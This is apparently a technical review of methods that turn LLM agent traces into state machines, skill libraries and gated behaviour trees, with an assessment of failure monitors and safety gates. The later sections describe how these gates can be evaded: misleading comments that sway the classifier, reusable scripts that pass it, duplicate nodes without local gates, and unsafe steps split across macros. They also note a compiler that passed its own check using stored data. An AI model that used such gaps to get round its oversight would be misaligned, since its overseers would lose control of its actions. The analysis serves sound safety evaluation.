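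Fitness therefore has to be read together with precision, which is how well a structure rejects sequences that the agent would not produce. Nobody has a list of such sequences, so the researchers made substitutes by generating random traces and shuffling real ones. Their machines rejected all the random traces and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. This shows that the machines don't accept everything, but the test is lenient because even a fairly permissive machine would reject nearly all shuffled traces. If 80% of the neighbouring pairs in shuffled traces were allowed, all 49 pairs in a 50-step trace would be allowed only about once in 56,000 traces.

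A harder test changes one step at a time. The machines rejected 90–100% of traces with an extra step and 77–100% of those with one activity replaced by another. They did worst on traces with a step deleted, rejecting 61–98%, with the lowest rate on the telecom tasks. This is a serious weakness because skipped steps, like the coffee agents', are among the things an auditor most wants to find.

Cho and colleagues also report precision scores of 0.00 to 0.80 for models built with standard process mining tools. These scores come from a different measure, which the paper doesn't apply to the new machines, so they can't show that the new machines are stricter.

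### Predicting the next step and the outcome

If a state machine describes an agent well, it should help predict what the agent will do. Cho and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini the beginning of a run, along with either a summary of what usually follows in the machine or workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, the earlier system that stores successful procedures as text, and asked it to predict the next activity. In a separate test, they used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

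| Dataset | States | Next step: workflows / machine | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom service | 43 | 28.5% / 45.6% | 0.941 |
| WebArena | 25 | 65.5% / 81.2% | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safe or unsafe runs) | 15 | 47.8% / 62.5% | 0.894 |
| Airline service | 18 | 56.5% / 57.3% | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | 25 | 67.7% / 70.5% | 0.799 |
| Retail service | 19 | 52.9% / 65.1% | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | 27 | 55.0% / 70.7% | 0.774 |
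| SWE-smith (synthetic coding tasks) | 10 | 74.7% / 100% | 0.703 |

The machine predicted the next step better on all eight datasets, but some of those steps were easy to predict. In the paper's example, the retail agent has just asked for an order's details, and the next event is the tool's reply, which followed in 100% of past cases and can be predicted without knowing the agent's strategy.

The perfect score on SWE-smith is probably an extreme case of this. The test may have used a coarser set of activities than the dataset's usual nine, one in which the agent and the tool take turns. In a version of the test without a language model, the machine again scored 100%, and always guessing the most common activity scored exactly 50%, as it would if two activities alternated. With the usual nine, knowing the last activity still leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next, and a neural network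 trained on them was right only 86% of the time.

How the machine is presented also matters. On the retail data, listing the whole machine gave 52.2%, slightly below the workflows, while a short list of likely next steps and common continuations gave 65.1%. The researchers chose this shorter format using the retail data, but it also worked on the other seven datasets. These results don't show that the machine gives an agent better advice. Agent Workflow Memory was built to help agents succeed, and a record that includes failures will naturally be better for forecasting an agent that often fails.

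To predict failure, the researchers recorded how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were there, and how many contained errors. They added measures of how unusual the run's transitions were. The estimated probability of a next activity is

(times it followed this state + 1) ÷ (all steps that followed this state + number of activities)

In the small example, edit and execute each followed search twice, and there are four activities. With one added to each count, the probability of an edit after a search is (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 4), or 3/8. A user message never followed a search, so its probability is 1/8. The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its probability, which is 1.4 bits for the edit and 3 bits for the user message. A run with many surprising steps may be going wrong.

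Fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, because failed runs mostly consist of familiar transitions. The richer features did much better, but the machine itself contributed modestly. With the same simple classifier on SWE-agent, features tied to the machine's states scored 0.813 and ordinary statistics of the activity sequence scored 0.793, but only the state-based set included message lengths and error rates. On the telecom tasks, a neural network scored 0.969 with the machine's features and 0.962 with ordinary ones.

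The state machine is more clearly useful for showing where runs go wrong. About 44% of SWE-agent's failed runs got stuck in an editing loop and averaged 99 steps. The other 56% averaged 29 steps, and nearly all of them ended with a wrong solution being submitted. A loop alarm would probably catch few of these. On other tasks it could also wrongly flag successful runs, since successful WebArena runs looped more than failed ones.

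### Warning before the run ends

Predicting failure is most useful while there is still time to stop the run. Cho and colleagues tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a SWE-agent run keeps returning to the same few states. The alarm came, on average, after 32% of the run. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were for runs that did fail.

Those figures are unimpressive given that 84.3% of the runs failed. Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor would flag about 805 of the 843 failures, but because only 85.9% of its alarms are correct, it would also flag about 132 of the 157 successes. Stopping a run at every alarm would therefore lose about 84% of the successful runs. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.904, while flagging every run would score 0.914. A much stricter threshold, which caught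 11.3% of the failures and raised no false alarms, would be more useful in practice.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, identify a deeper problem with this kind of result. A predictor can score well without being able to tell which attempts at a given task will fail. The paper describes two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, without looking at the runs. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and the other 18 are ties that count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90.

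The same thing happened across 80,036 SWE-agent runs, where a predictor based only on how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945. AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful runs, and in more than 99.9% of these pairs the two runs differed in the task, the model or both. On the customer service benchmark that Cho and colleagues used, predictors of this kind had a median AUROC of 0.855. Cho and colleagues split traces at random, and four models had attempted the same tasks, so many test tasks must also have appeared in the training data. Much of the 0.941 on telecom could therefore reflect how hard each task was.

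Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the state machine predictor and matched its published score of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs. They then tested it and other monitors early in runs. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, these monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A separate predictor trained on the SWE-agent runs improved from 0.54 after five turns to 0.65 after twenty, so some warning signs appear later. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. With a limited budget, choosing which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping early.

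They also object to testing a monitor at a fixed percentage of the run, as Cho and colleagues do in their AUROC curves for early prediction. Nobody knows during a run when it is 25% complete. Testing at that point therefore reveals information about the run's final length, which helps predict failure because failed coding runs tend to be longer.

Other signals have the same problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares five measures of an agent's uncertainty, including the confidence it expresses in words. Halfway through a run, none had an average AUROC above 0.60. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activity inside the network predicts failure earlier than behaviour does, which would put machines built only from traces at a disadvantage. The earlier prediction may partly reflect task difficulty too, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that internal signals were also weak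 early on when they compared attempts at the same task.

### Statistical merging and the transfer of a strategy

A machine can remember more if the program doesn't automatically merge every node with the same last activity. Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, starts with the same kind of prefix tree but merges two nodes only if similar things happen after them. For each possible next step, it compares the step's frequency at the two nodes, *f*₁ and *f*₂, which the runs have visited *n*₁ and *n*₂ times. It allows the merge if

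|*f*₁ − *f*₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

The setting ε determines how readily the algorithm merges nodes. When ε is 0.05, the square root is 1.36. The algorithm then makes the same comparison for the nodes that follow.

In the earlier trace, an edit always follows the first search and never follows the second, so the frequencies are 1 and 0, a difference of 1. With two copies of the trace, the formula allows a difference of 1.92, so Alergia merges the two searches as before. With eight copies, the formula allows only 0.96, so they stay separate. The machine then has one state for searching before the edit and another for searching after it. Alergia has learned from the data that this agent edits before it executes, so the machine rejects the sequence user, search, execute.

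Small samples limit this advantage. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025), which describes a software library for such algorithms, warns that methods of this family merge states too aggressively when data are scarce. A wrong merge in a description can mislead a reader, but it does less harm than wrongly merging two macros that an agent will execute.

*ATLAS* combines Alergia with categories made by a language model. Its test case is an agent that looks for security weaknesses in computers set up for practice and succeeds if it gains full control. The raw actions and replies vary too much to compare directly, so a language model reads all the traces and proposes categories for both. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step with an action category and a reply category, such as "looked up user information" and "found something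 useful". Alergia turns the labelled traces into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

The researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash to collect 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 practice machines. In one chain, after the agent found a usable weakness, it succeeded at the next step only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Such estimates are rough. At ε = 0.05, two states visited 20 times each stay separate only if they differ by more than 60 percentage points. One learned chain has 57 states, and 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, so the agent visited each state at most about seven times on average.

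A chain of 57 states is also hard to read. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced it to 7 states. For another machine, the researchers kept the most likely transitions and collapsed each loop into a single state, which reduced 41 states to 7 but hid an important step inside one of the loops. They haven't yet tested whether these diagrams help users understand an agent.

They did test whether the chains could help weaker models. Each small model made five attempts on each of the 12 machines, or 60 in total, with different kinds of help.

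| Help from the learned chain | Ministral 8B successes | Ministral 14B successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (5.0%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| List of the most common steps to success | 1 (1.7%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Short strategy written by a larger model | 5 (8.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Longer guide written by a larger model | 5 (8.3%) | 13 (21.7%) |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 (28.3%) | 23 (38.3%) |

In the best mode, a program tracks the run's current state in the chain and suggests one next action. The small model carries out the action and classifies the result, and the program moves to the matching state. The small models had trouble keeping their place in a list of instructions, and the program did this for them. Used this way, a description starts to direct the agent, much as a Gated Behavior Tree does.

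The help evidently worked very well on some machines and not at all on others. The 8B model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on four machines and failed all 40 attempts on the other eight. The 14B model succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts on six machines and never on the other six. Since the chains came from the same 12 machines, the test shows that a strategy can pass from one model to another but not that it works on a new target. The program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and the researchers didn't test those features without the chain.

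### Merging by risk and linking by data

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Alergia to build state machines that warn of failure. It groups histories by risk, merging two nodes if the runs that reach them fail at similar rates. Suppose 30% of runs fail after one node and 50% after another. With 100 observations of each and ε = 0.05, the merge test allows a difference of 27 points, so the nodes can merge. With 10,000 observations of each, it allows only 2.7 points, so they must stay separate. The resulting machines averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark, and kept about 91% of the score of the neural network they were paired with. That score pools many tasks, so it may partly measure task difficulty.

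Huang and colleagues got the more persuasive result by combining one state machine with monitors for five rules about how a retail agent may use its tools. The monitors add some of the memory that the states lack. They checked the flagged violations against the original traces. Of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, so a library built from those runs could have stored the violations as good practice.

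Even with more memory, a state machine records the order of steps but not which step used which result. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, reconstruct these links much as TraceCompiler does, by matching values in one tool's output with the arguments of later calls. They then group similar calls from different runs and draw all the runs as one graph. In an example from gene analysis, the highest-scoring run went directly from the data to the result, while two lower-scoring runs made extra calls off that path. The researchers have labelled 234 links in ten traces by hand to check the reconstruction, but a full evaluation is still under way.

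## When two recorded steps count as the same macro

Suppose an agent deletes a temporary log in one trace and an old source file in another, each with one call to the same tool. If a program stores both steps as a single macro called "delete an unneeded file", an agent that follows that macro may delete code that the project still uses. If the program stores every such step as its own macro, the library fills up with macros for deleting a log, a cache or a backup, and the agent has to choose among them even when any of them would work.

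A merge also combines the two steps' records. In a Gated Behavior Tree, each node keeps success rates for groups of similar situations, defined by features such as resource type and risk level. Both deletions would probably fall into the same group. If a hundred log deletions succeed and five source deletions fail, the merged node shows a 95% success rate for that group, even though deleting source files has never worked. Any step that followed one deletion can also now follow the other, as in a state machine that merges all steps that share the same last activity.

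### The merge rule for Gated Behavior Trees

When Li and colleagues add a successful trace to their tree, their program compares each new macro with the macros that already follow the same parent. It merges the new macro into an existing one only if the pair passes three tests:

- The discrete features match exactly. These are the types of tool used, with the number of calls to each, the types of resource involved, whether any action was risky, and the kinds of change to the environment.
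- The usage statistics have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. They cover how often the macro used each tool, how large its edits were and how many changes it made.
- The descriptions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

The program computes the first two sets of features from the logs, and a language model writes the descriptions.

Suppose the tree already has a macro for deleting the log left by a test run. To keep the arithmetic short, let its statistics be three invented numbers between 0 and 1: the share of calls that use the file tool (1), the size of the change (0.2) and the number of files changed (0.1). A second trace deletes a cache file, with statistics of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The cosine similarity is

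(1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (√1.05 × √1.17) = 1.09 ÷ 1.108 = 0.98

A third trace deletes a source file three times the size of the log, with statistics of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 0.94. With invented similarities for the descriptions, the program would decide as follows:

| New macro | Discrete features | Statistics | Description | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache file that the tests created | Same | 0.98 | 0.91 | Merge |
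| Delete the old parser module | Same | 0.94 | 0.72 | Keep separate |

The program kept the deletion of the source file separate only because of its description. Every deletion counts as risky, and both targets are files, so the discrete features match unless the resource types are more specific than "file". If the language model had described the third step as "remove a file that is no longer needed", the similarity might have been 0.87, and the program would have merged the step.

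The rule can also be too strict. Because the number of tool calls must match exactly, a macro that reads two files can't merge with one that reads three, even if both are used to find the same function. The result may also depend on the order of the traces. Suppose B is similar enough to merge with A and with C, but A and C are too different to merge. If B comes first, all three can end up in one node, but if A comes first and keeps its description, B joins it and C stays separate.

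The program also never merges a step into a node that has its own gates, which a node gets after playing a part in an unsafe run. This prevents two different actions from sharing a node where something has already gone wrong. But if a later trace contains the same step as a gated node, the program adds it as a new node, and the published rule doesn't copy the gates to it. An agent could then reach the same action through the duplicate, with only the global gates to check it.

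### Audits and rephrased prompts

Li and colleagues also audit busy nodes that have no gates of their own, and split any that cover different behaviours. This is sensible because a bad merge at a busy node affects the most runs. They don't specify how much traffic triggers an audit, what evidence justifies a split, or how they divide the old success record among the new nodes.

Because so much depends on the descriptions, the researchers check unsafe or risky traces by rephrasing the summarising prompt five times. Any file edit or program launch counts as risky, so the check covers nearly all coding traces, with exceptions such as a trace that only reads ordinary files.

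The test sets only one numerical limit, which applies to where a trace is cut. Any two versions must share at least 90% of the cut points that appear in either. In a trace with 12 cuts, moving one would leave 11 shared points out of 13, or 85%, and the trace would fail. But fixed rules make the cuts, so the versions always share 100% of them. The test sets no such limit for the descriptions.

A consistent description can still be too vague. If the model describes both deletions as "remove an unneeded file" under all five prompts, both traces pass and the program may merge them. This can happen because the test compares several descriptions of one segment and doesn't check whether two segments do the same thing, which is what a merge depends on.

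### Grouping by control flow, request or description

Guo and colleagues lean towards merging. In SKILL-DISCO, a language model groups operations that share a goal and a pattern of actions, including loops and branches. It works through small batches, then combines groups across batches. The researchers prompt it to judge operations by their recorded actions instead of their names, ignore differences in objects and locations, and "when in doubt, MERGE".

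Under these instructions, the two deletions would probably become one skill, such as `delete_file(path)`. That is safer than a node labelled "delete an unneeded file", because the calling model has to supply the path and the name doesn't imply that the file is safe to delete. Merging steps does less harm if the difference between them is kept as a parameter.

To decide which groups should become skills, SKILL-DISCO estimates a reusability score:

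reusability = traces that contain the pattern ÷ all traces

If 60 of 200 household traces include heating something, a heating skill scores 0.30. The score measures how common a pattern is, but not whether the grouped operations have the same effect. Suppose another 50 traces include cooling something. Merging both into "use an appliance" would raise the score to 0.55, so a bad merge can look like an improvement. The score becomes part of the skill's confidence rating. Tests on held-out tasks might catch the mistake, but only if they include a case where the difference between heating and cooling matters.

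El Yadouni and Li would rather merge too little than too much. They reason that splitting one intent in two still produces two valid workflows, while mixing two intents corrupts the workflow. TraceCompiler groups whole traces by the user's intent before it looks for a shared workflow. It turns each conversation into a vector that gives the request double weight and usually includes the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It then merges two groups if the average similarity between their members is at least 0.45, and sets aside groups with fewer than five traces.

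Cautious grouping left about half the data without a workflow, though. On 720 synthetic travel conversations, the method formed 50 groups, 42 of which contained conversations from a single travel domain, but the groups covered only 357 conversations. The result also doesn't reproduce on the released data, which is in a different format from the lost original. There, the closest setting gave 12 groups, and the share of conversations that matched their group's main domain fell from 93% to 55%. A similarity threshold that splits too much in one format can evidently merge too much in another.

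At this stage, Huang and colleagues' method for mining phone macros uses only the macros' descriptions. It groups "create a reminder" with "add a reminder", then keeps one macro from each group at random and drops the others. This works for synonyms, but it is riskier for pairs with opposite effects that share most of their words, such as "turn captions on" and "turn captions off". A similar merge in the logs, between adding and removing songs, stopped TraceCompiler from producing its playlist workflow.

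### Does merging help?

There is little evidence on any of these rules. Li and colleagues test their tree without its local gates, its recovery system and several parts of its repair process, but they never change the merge rule. Guo and colleagues' score fell steeply when they made skills from each trace separately, but this change removed the normalising, the extraction of operations and the clustering together. El Yadouni and Li don't report how their workflows change with the threshold. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear drop on three benchmarks without merging and pruning, but it removes the two together.

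One experiment isolates merging, although it uses written lessons instead of executable macros. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that make many attempts at the same machine-learning problem and save lessons as they go, changing one part of the agent's memory at a time. In the merging version, the program combined a new lesson with an existing one if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8. Across three models and two benchmarks, this raised scores by an average of 2.2% over keeping every lesson. Deleting any lesson that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row raised them by 4.1% and beat merging in all six comparisons.

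Some of those margins are tiny. On machine-learning competitions, gpt-6-sol scored 93.2 with every lesson kept, 94.0 with merging and 94.1 with deletion. It selected only about one lesson for every two attempts, so changes to the library could make little difference. Combining two pieces of advice is also less risky than merging two macros that an agent will run.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, measured how skills affect task success instead of comparing their wording. They ran an agent on 15 tasks with 12 random selections from its skill library, giving each skill a 40% chance of being included in each selection. A skill's effect on a task is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. If the agent succeeded in four of five runs with a skill and two of seven without it, the estimate would be 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51. A rule about checking Spotify playback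 had an average effect of −0.067. In one shopping task, the agent found a suitable coffee grinder only after the researchers hid this rule and another irrelevant one.

Wang and colleagues report that many skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, but with so few runs, much of this variation could be chance. Each estimate of a skill's effect on a task has a standard deviation of up to 0.29. If a skill had no effect and the agent had a 50% chance of passing each task, the gap between the skill's highest and lowest estimates over 15 tasks would still average about 1.0. The results on new tasks are more convincing. On AppWorld's harder test set, GPT-5.1 scored 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with an earlier method's library, and 66.4% when the new method hid skills it predicted would do harm, though the new library also had five hand-written skills. The new method still merges skills by the similarity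 of their text, and uses the measured effects only to decide which one to keep.

### The utility problem

Planning researchers have known since the 1980s that saving macros can make a planner slower, which they call the utility problem. A macro shortens some solutions but adds an option at every step of every search. Suppose a planner has 10 possible actions and needs six of them in the right order. If it tries every sequence of six, it has 10⁶, or one million, to check. A macro that replaces three of those actions shortens the solution to four steps with 11 options at each, which leaves 11⁴, or 14,641, sequences. Adding 29 macros that don't help with this problem raises the options per step to 40 and the number of sequences to 40⁴, or 2.56 million. In this example, the planner has more sequences to check than it would without macros once the library has 22 of them. Near-duplicates are especially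 wasteful because they add options without shortening any more solutions.

An LLM agent doesn't try every sequence, so extra macros cause it other problems, such as more text to read. Guo and colleagues' agent read 107,528 input tokens per game with 43 overlapping skills and 8,468 with the five merged ones. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Codex used an average of 1.93 million tokens when it loaded a library of 500 skills in full, and 5.84 million with 2,000 skills. Retrieving only the most similar skills kept the average between 1.10 and 1.24 million.

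Long skill texts can also make the agent less successful. In *SkillAlign* (2026), MiniMax M2.7 scored 47.9 on household tasks when it was given 1,000 skills in full, and 72.1 when it was given compressed versions. But a large library isn't always a problem. *SkillOps* (2026) tests several methods with between 200 and 2,000 skills, and the performance of most barely changed. One planner succeeded on 51.0% of tasks with the smallest library and 52.4% with the largest, although another method lost about four percentage points for every thousand skills added.

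Performance can also fall while an agent still has few skills. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave an agent one relevant skill and added others at random. Most of the decline came between one skill and ten, and going up to 30 made little further difference. When agents failed, they usually called no skill, and less often called the wrong one.

The similarity of skills seems to matter more than their number. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200, a drop Li compares to the limits of human working memory.

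A simpler explanation for much of the apparent limit could be difficulty in telling near-duplicate skills apart, although Li intended each task to fit only one skill. The library's 200 skills are five versions of each of 40 types. A model that always found the right type but guessed among the available versions would be right about 39% of the time with 100 skills and 20% with 200. Li's fitted curves give 41–45% and about 20% for the same library sizes.

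In a second experiment, both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 were ten pairs of similar skills, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18–30%. Merging these two skills would be a mistake because they give different answers, so clearer descriptions are the better remedy.

Real libraries contain many duplicates. *SkillCenter* (2026) finds that 11.5% of the 216,938 skills in its collection belong to a group with nearly identical text. In one pair, only the version number and date differed. The share of redundant skills is probably higher, since comparing text misses skills that do the same thing in different words.

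### Testing a merge by substitution

Researchers could choose between merge rules by testing whether merged macros can replace each other. For each pair that a rule would merge, they would restore the environment to its state just before one macro ran, run the other macro instead, and let the task continue. They would then repeat the test with the macros swapped. With the two deletions, they would discover the missing source file when they compared the final files or ran the project's tests. Li and colleagues already replay old runs from saved states to check repairs to their tree, so they have most of what this test needs.

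A single run can expose a difference in final states, but comparing success rates takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 65%, researchers would need about 330 runs with each macro. They would also have to test a range of starting states, since two macros may be interchangeable in most situations but not all. For instance, deleting a temporary file is harmless after a program finishes, but not while the program is still using it.

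Each rule would then have two error rates: how often it merges macros with different effects, and how often it separates macros with the same effect. Researchers could run Li and colleagues' thresholds, Guo and colleagues' prompt and simple description matching on the same traces and compare the results. The best balance between the two errors depends on how the agent uses the library. If it runs macros on files that nobody can restore, keeping a few hundred duplicates is reasonable if that avoids one bad merge. If it only reads them as advice, the program can merge more freely.

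## What passing a check establishes

Suppose a compiler turns the weekly alarm request into a workflow and reports that the workflow is "verified". This could mean any of four things. The workflow may be well formed, meaning each step leads to another step that exists. It may reproduce a past run by making the same changes to the same phone. It may succeed on held-out tasks, such as requests from people whose alarms the compiler never saw. Or it may satisfy a stated property in every reachable state, such as never switching off the alarm it has just moved, whatever alarms the phone contains.

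A well-formed workflow can still do the wrong thing, and one that reproduces a past run may only have stored the answer. Success on held-out tasks is weak evidence that a workflow will handle requests unlike those tasks. Checking that a property holds in every reachable state covers cases nobody tested, but only for properties someone thought to specify.

Two more systems help show the differences. Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service described in *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), learns skills from agents' runs. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that controls an agent with explicit rules and repairs the rules when the agent fails.

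| System | Well formed | Reproduces past runs | Succeeds on held-out tasks | Property in every reachable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Behavior Tree | Yes | Replays old runs after each repair | Yes, but the scores conflict | Only that gates check each high-risk action |
| Typed workflows | Yes | Yes | 30 of 30, with familiar requests | Only which routes are possible |
| SKILL-DISCO | Yes | Not required | Yes | No |
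| Cho and colleagues' state machines | Yes | Yes, with replay fitness of at least 0.997 | They don't carry out tasks | No |
| Zep Agent Skills | Yes | Raises success on repeated tasks | Yes, on ALFWorld | No |
| Kintsugi | Yes | Yes, on protected cases | Yes | No |

### What a gate reads

In a Gated Behavior Tree, gates run before every high-risk action, which means writing or deleting a file, starting a program, sending data over the network, or reading something sensitive, such as a password file. For each attempt, Li and colleagues' software takes a structured record directly from the sandbox. The record contains the type of action, the file path or web address, the program and its arguments, the size and type of any content, and up to four earlier high-risk actions from the same macro. The software resolves each path to its real location first, so an agent can't use a roundabout path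 to disguise a file outside its workspace.

A coded gate is an ordinary function that takes this record and returns "allow" or "block" with a message. One might block any write outside the workspace. Another might block a network transfer if the recent history shows that the agent read a password file and then packed it into an archive. Because these functions don't use the model's explanations, no wording in a prompt or on a web page can change their result.

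Some hazards are in the content, such as a harmful script with a harmless-looking file name. For these, a second kind of gate sends part of the record and up to 1,000 characters of the content to Llama Guard 3 8B, a small model trained to recognise unsafe material, which must output SAFE or UNSAFE. Li and colleagues' argument that no prompting choice can bypass the gates holds only for the coded ones. The classifier's input includes text that the agent wrote, so a misleading comment might affect its output, and it can't detect harmful code outside the excerpt.

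The classifier runs at temperature 0, so it always picks its most likely answer. Its answers are therefore repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If it passes a harmful script once, it will pass the same script every time, and an attacker who finds one such script can reuse it.

Global gates apply to every high-risk action, whether or not the agent is following the tree. Local gates apply only at the nodes where past runs went wrong. An action runs only if it passes every gate that applies.

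### From an unsafe run to a new gate

The OpenHands sandbox has monitors that report violations, such as deleting a protected folder. When a monitor reports a violation that the gates missed, the program looks for the shortest stretch of the run that still causes it. Suppose an agent copies a password file into its workspace at action 38, packs it into an archive at action 39 and sends it to an outside server at action 40. The program finds the first violation by binary search, then cuts actions from both ends and replays what remains from a saved state. If the violation disappears when the program cuts either action 38 or action 40, the shortest stretch is those three actions.

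Every macro that overlaps the window can then get its own gates. A language model receives records of the unsafe actions and of similar safe ones, and writes a Python function to separate them. The program accepts the function only if it blocks all the unsafe records and no more than a small share of the safe ones, which is 1% for a global gate and 2% for a local gate.

This acceptance test uses no held-out unsafe records, so a function that merely listed the logged ones would pass perfectly. It would block all of them and no safe ones, but it would miss any new unsafe action. The false-alarm limits also apply to each gate separately, so ten global gates that each wrongly blocked a different 1% of safe actions would together block 10% of them.

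Li and colleagues require that if the old version of a gate blocks a record in its log of unsafe actions, the new version must block it too. They call this rule experience-grounded monotonicity. It ensures that logged actions stay blocked, but not similar ones. For instance, a gate that blocks every write to the system folder could be narrowed to block only writes to the two files in its log and still satisfy the rule. A separate restriction prevents the repair process from deleting or weakening any gate.

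Each repair to the tree must also pass two regression tests. In the first, the program replays old successful runs from the state just before the changed node, and their success rate may fall by at most two percentage points. In the second, it replays unsafe runs from that part of the tree and checks that the gates still block them. If the program compares each repair only with the version before it, ten repairs could each pass the first test and together lower success by 20 points.

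### Violations and false alarms

The number of coding tasks with a violation fell from 14 to 1 when gpt-4o used the repaired tree and all its gates.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o without gates | 14 of 500 (2.8%) | 28 of 812 (3.4%) | 7 of 448 (1.6%) |
| Global gates only | 4 (0.8%) | 7 (0.9%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Repaired tree, global gates only | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (0.4%) | Not reported |
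| Repaired tree, all gates | 1 (0.2%) | 2 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |

The global gates account for most of the reduction. There is very little evidence that local gates help, since they removed one violation on each of the two benchmarks where Li and colleagues tested them separately. The final coding figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 1.1%.

All these rates look lower because Li and colleagues take the majority outcome of three runs, so a violation in only one run doesn't count. If the runs were independent, an agent that broke a rule in 10% of its runs would get a reported rate of 2.8%, and one that broke it in 2.6% would get 0.2%. Repeated runs at temperature 0 tend to be similar, so the true rates are probably closer to the reported ones. But a majority vote is a poor way to measure safety, because a single violation, such as deleting a folder, is a problem even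 if the other two runs go well.

The gates also blocked far more actions than one would expect from the number of violations. With global gates alone, the coding agent attempted an average of 6.2 high-risk actions per run, and the gates blocked 0.7 of them, or 11%. Even if 10% of runs would have broken a rule without gates, the gates blocked seven actions for every such run. Retries may explain some of these blocks, but others probably stopped actions that the monitors would have allowed. Li and colleagues don't report how many blocks were mistaken. Any mistaken blocks seem to have done little harm, since the global gates barely affected task success.

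The gates had larger effects on benchmarks designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. On AgentHarm, which scores how far an agent carries out harmful requests, gpt-4o's score fell from 71.8 to 19.0 with global gates and to 9.6 with the repaired tree. On Agent Security Bench, the share of successful attacks fell from 64.4% to 13.1% with global gates and to 7.0% with the repaired tree. The agent's performance without an attack barely changed, from 71.3% to 70.4%. The paper gives no results with coded gates alone, so Llama Guard may account for much of the improvement.

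Li and colleagues also tested whether the gates still blocked 18,400 logged unsafe records after repair. None got through, even when they skipped the regression tests. This is expected because the repair process can't delete or weaken a gate, and each new node inherits its parent's gates. The result is a useful check that the software follows its own rule, but it provides no evidence about actions outside the log.

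The log is also surprisingly large. At the 2.8% rate, with one record per unsafe run, collecting 18,400 records would take about 657,000 runs. Li and colleagues may have used tasks that cause more violations, or taken several records from each run, but they don't say.

### Hazards that the gates miss

The monitors determine which runs count as unsafe, what the gates learn to block, and how many violations the paper reports. A hazard that no monitor flags is missing from both the log and the results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their near-zero violation rates partly reflect the limits of the monitors. A coded gate checks the command that starts a program, but not what the program does once it is running.

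The gates can also miss unsafe behaviour spread over a long sequence. The record covers only the last four high-risk actions, so if an agent reads a password file, writes four ordinary files and then sends data, the record no longer includes the first step. The record also resets with each macro, so if the agent reads the file in one macro and sends it in the next, the second macro's record doesn't include the read. This split is likely, because the rules for cutting traces start a new macro when the agent switches to a different kind of tool, such as from the file system to the browser. Shrinking an unsafe run doesn't solve the problem, since it may leave a window of 20 actions, which is too long for any gate to take as input.

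A local gate protects only its own node. The agent can still carry out the blocked action at a duplicate node or outside the tree, even if the unsafe record remains in the log and the gate remains in place.

A gate can also go on blocking acceptable actions indefinitely. Suppose a company forbids its agents from sending data to a certain server, and a gate learns to block such transfers. A year later, the company starts using that server for backups. The old record is still in the log, so every later version of the gate must block the transfer, and the repair process can't remove the gate. The same thing happens if a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action. The rule prevents the gates from becoming weaker unnoticed, but someone needs the authority to correct the log.

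### Workflows that checked the wrong thing

García-Carrasco and colleagues first check the form of each compiled workflow, which catches errors such as a missing field. The compiler then compares the changes the workflow makes with those in the traces. Two early failures show that a workflow could pass a check that tested the wrong thing.

In one case, the compiler rebuilt the list of artists for the artist task from its traces, ran the workflow against this copy and reported success. The workflow agreed with the copy because both came from the same traces, but it had not used the music app. The researchers then required every operation to read or change the real system. Their instructions to the compiler now warn that reproducing the trace does not count as a check if the workflow takes its answers from its own stored data.

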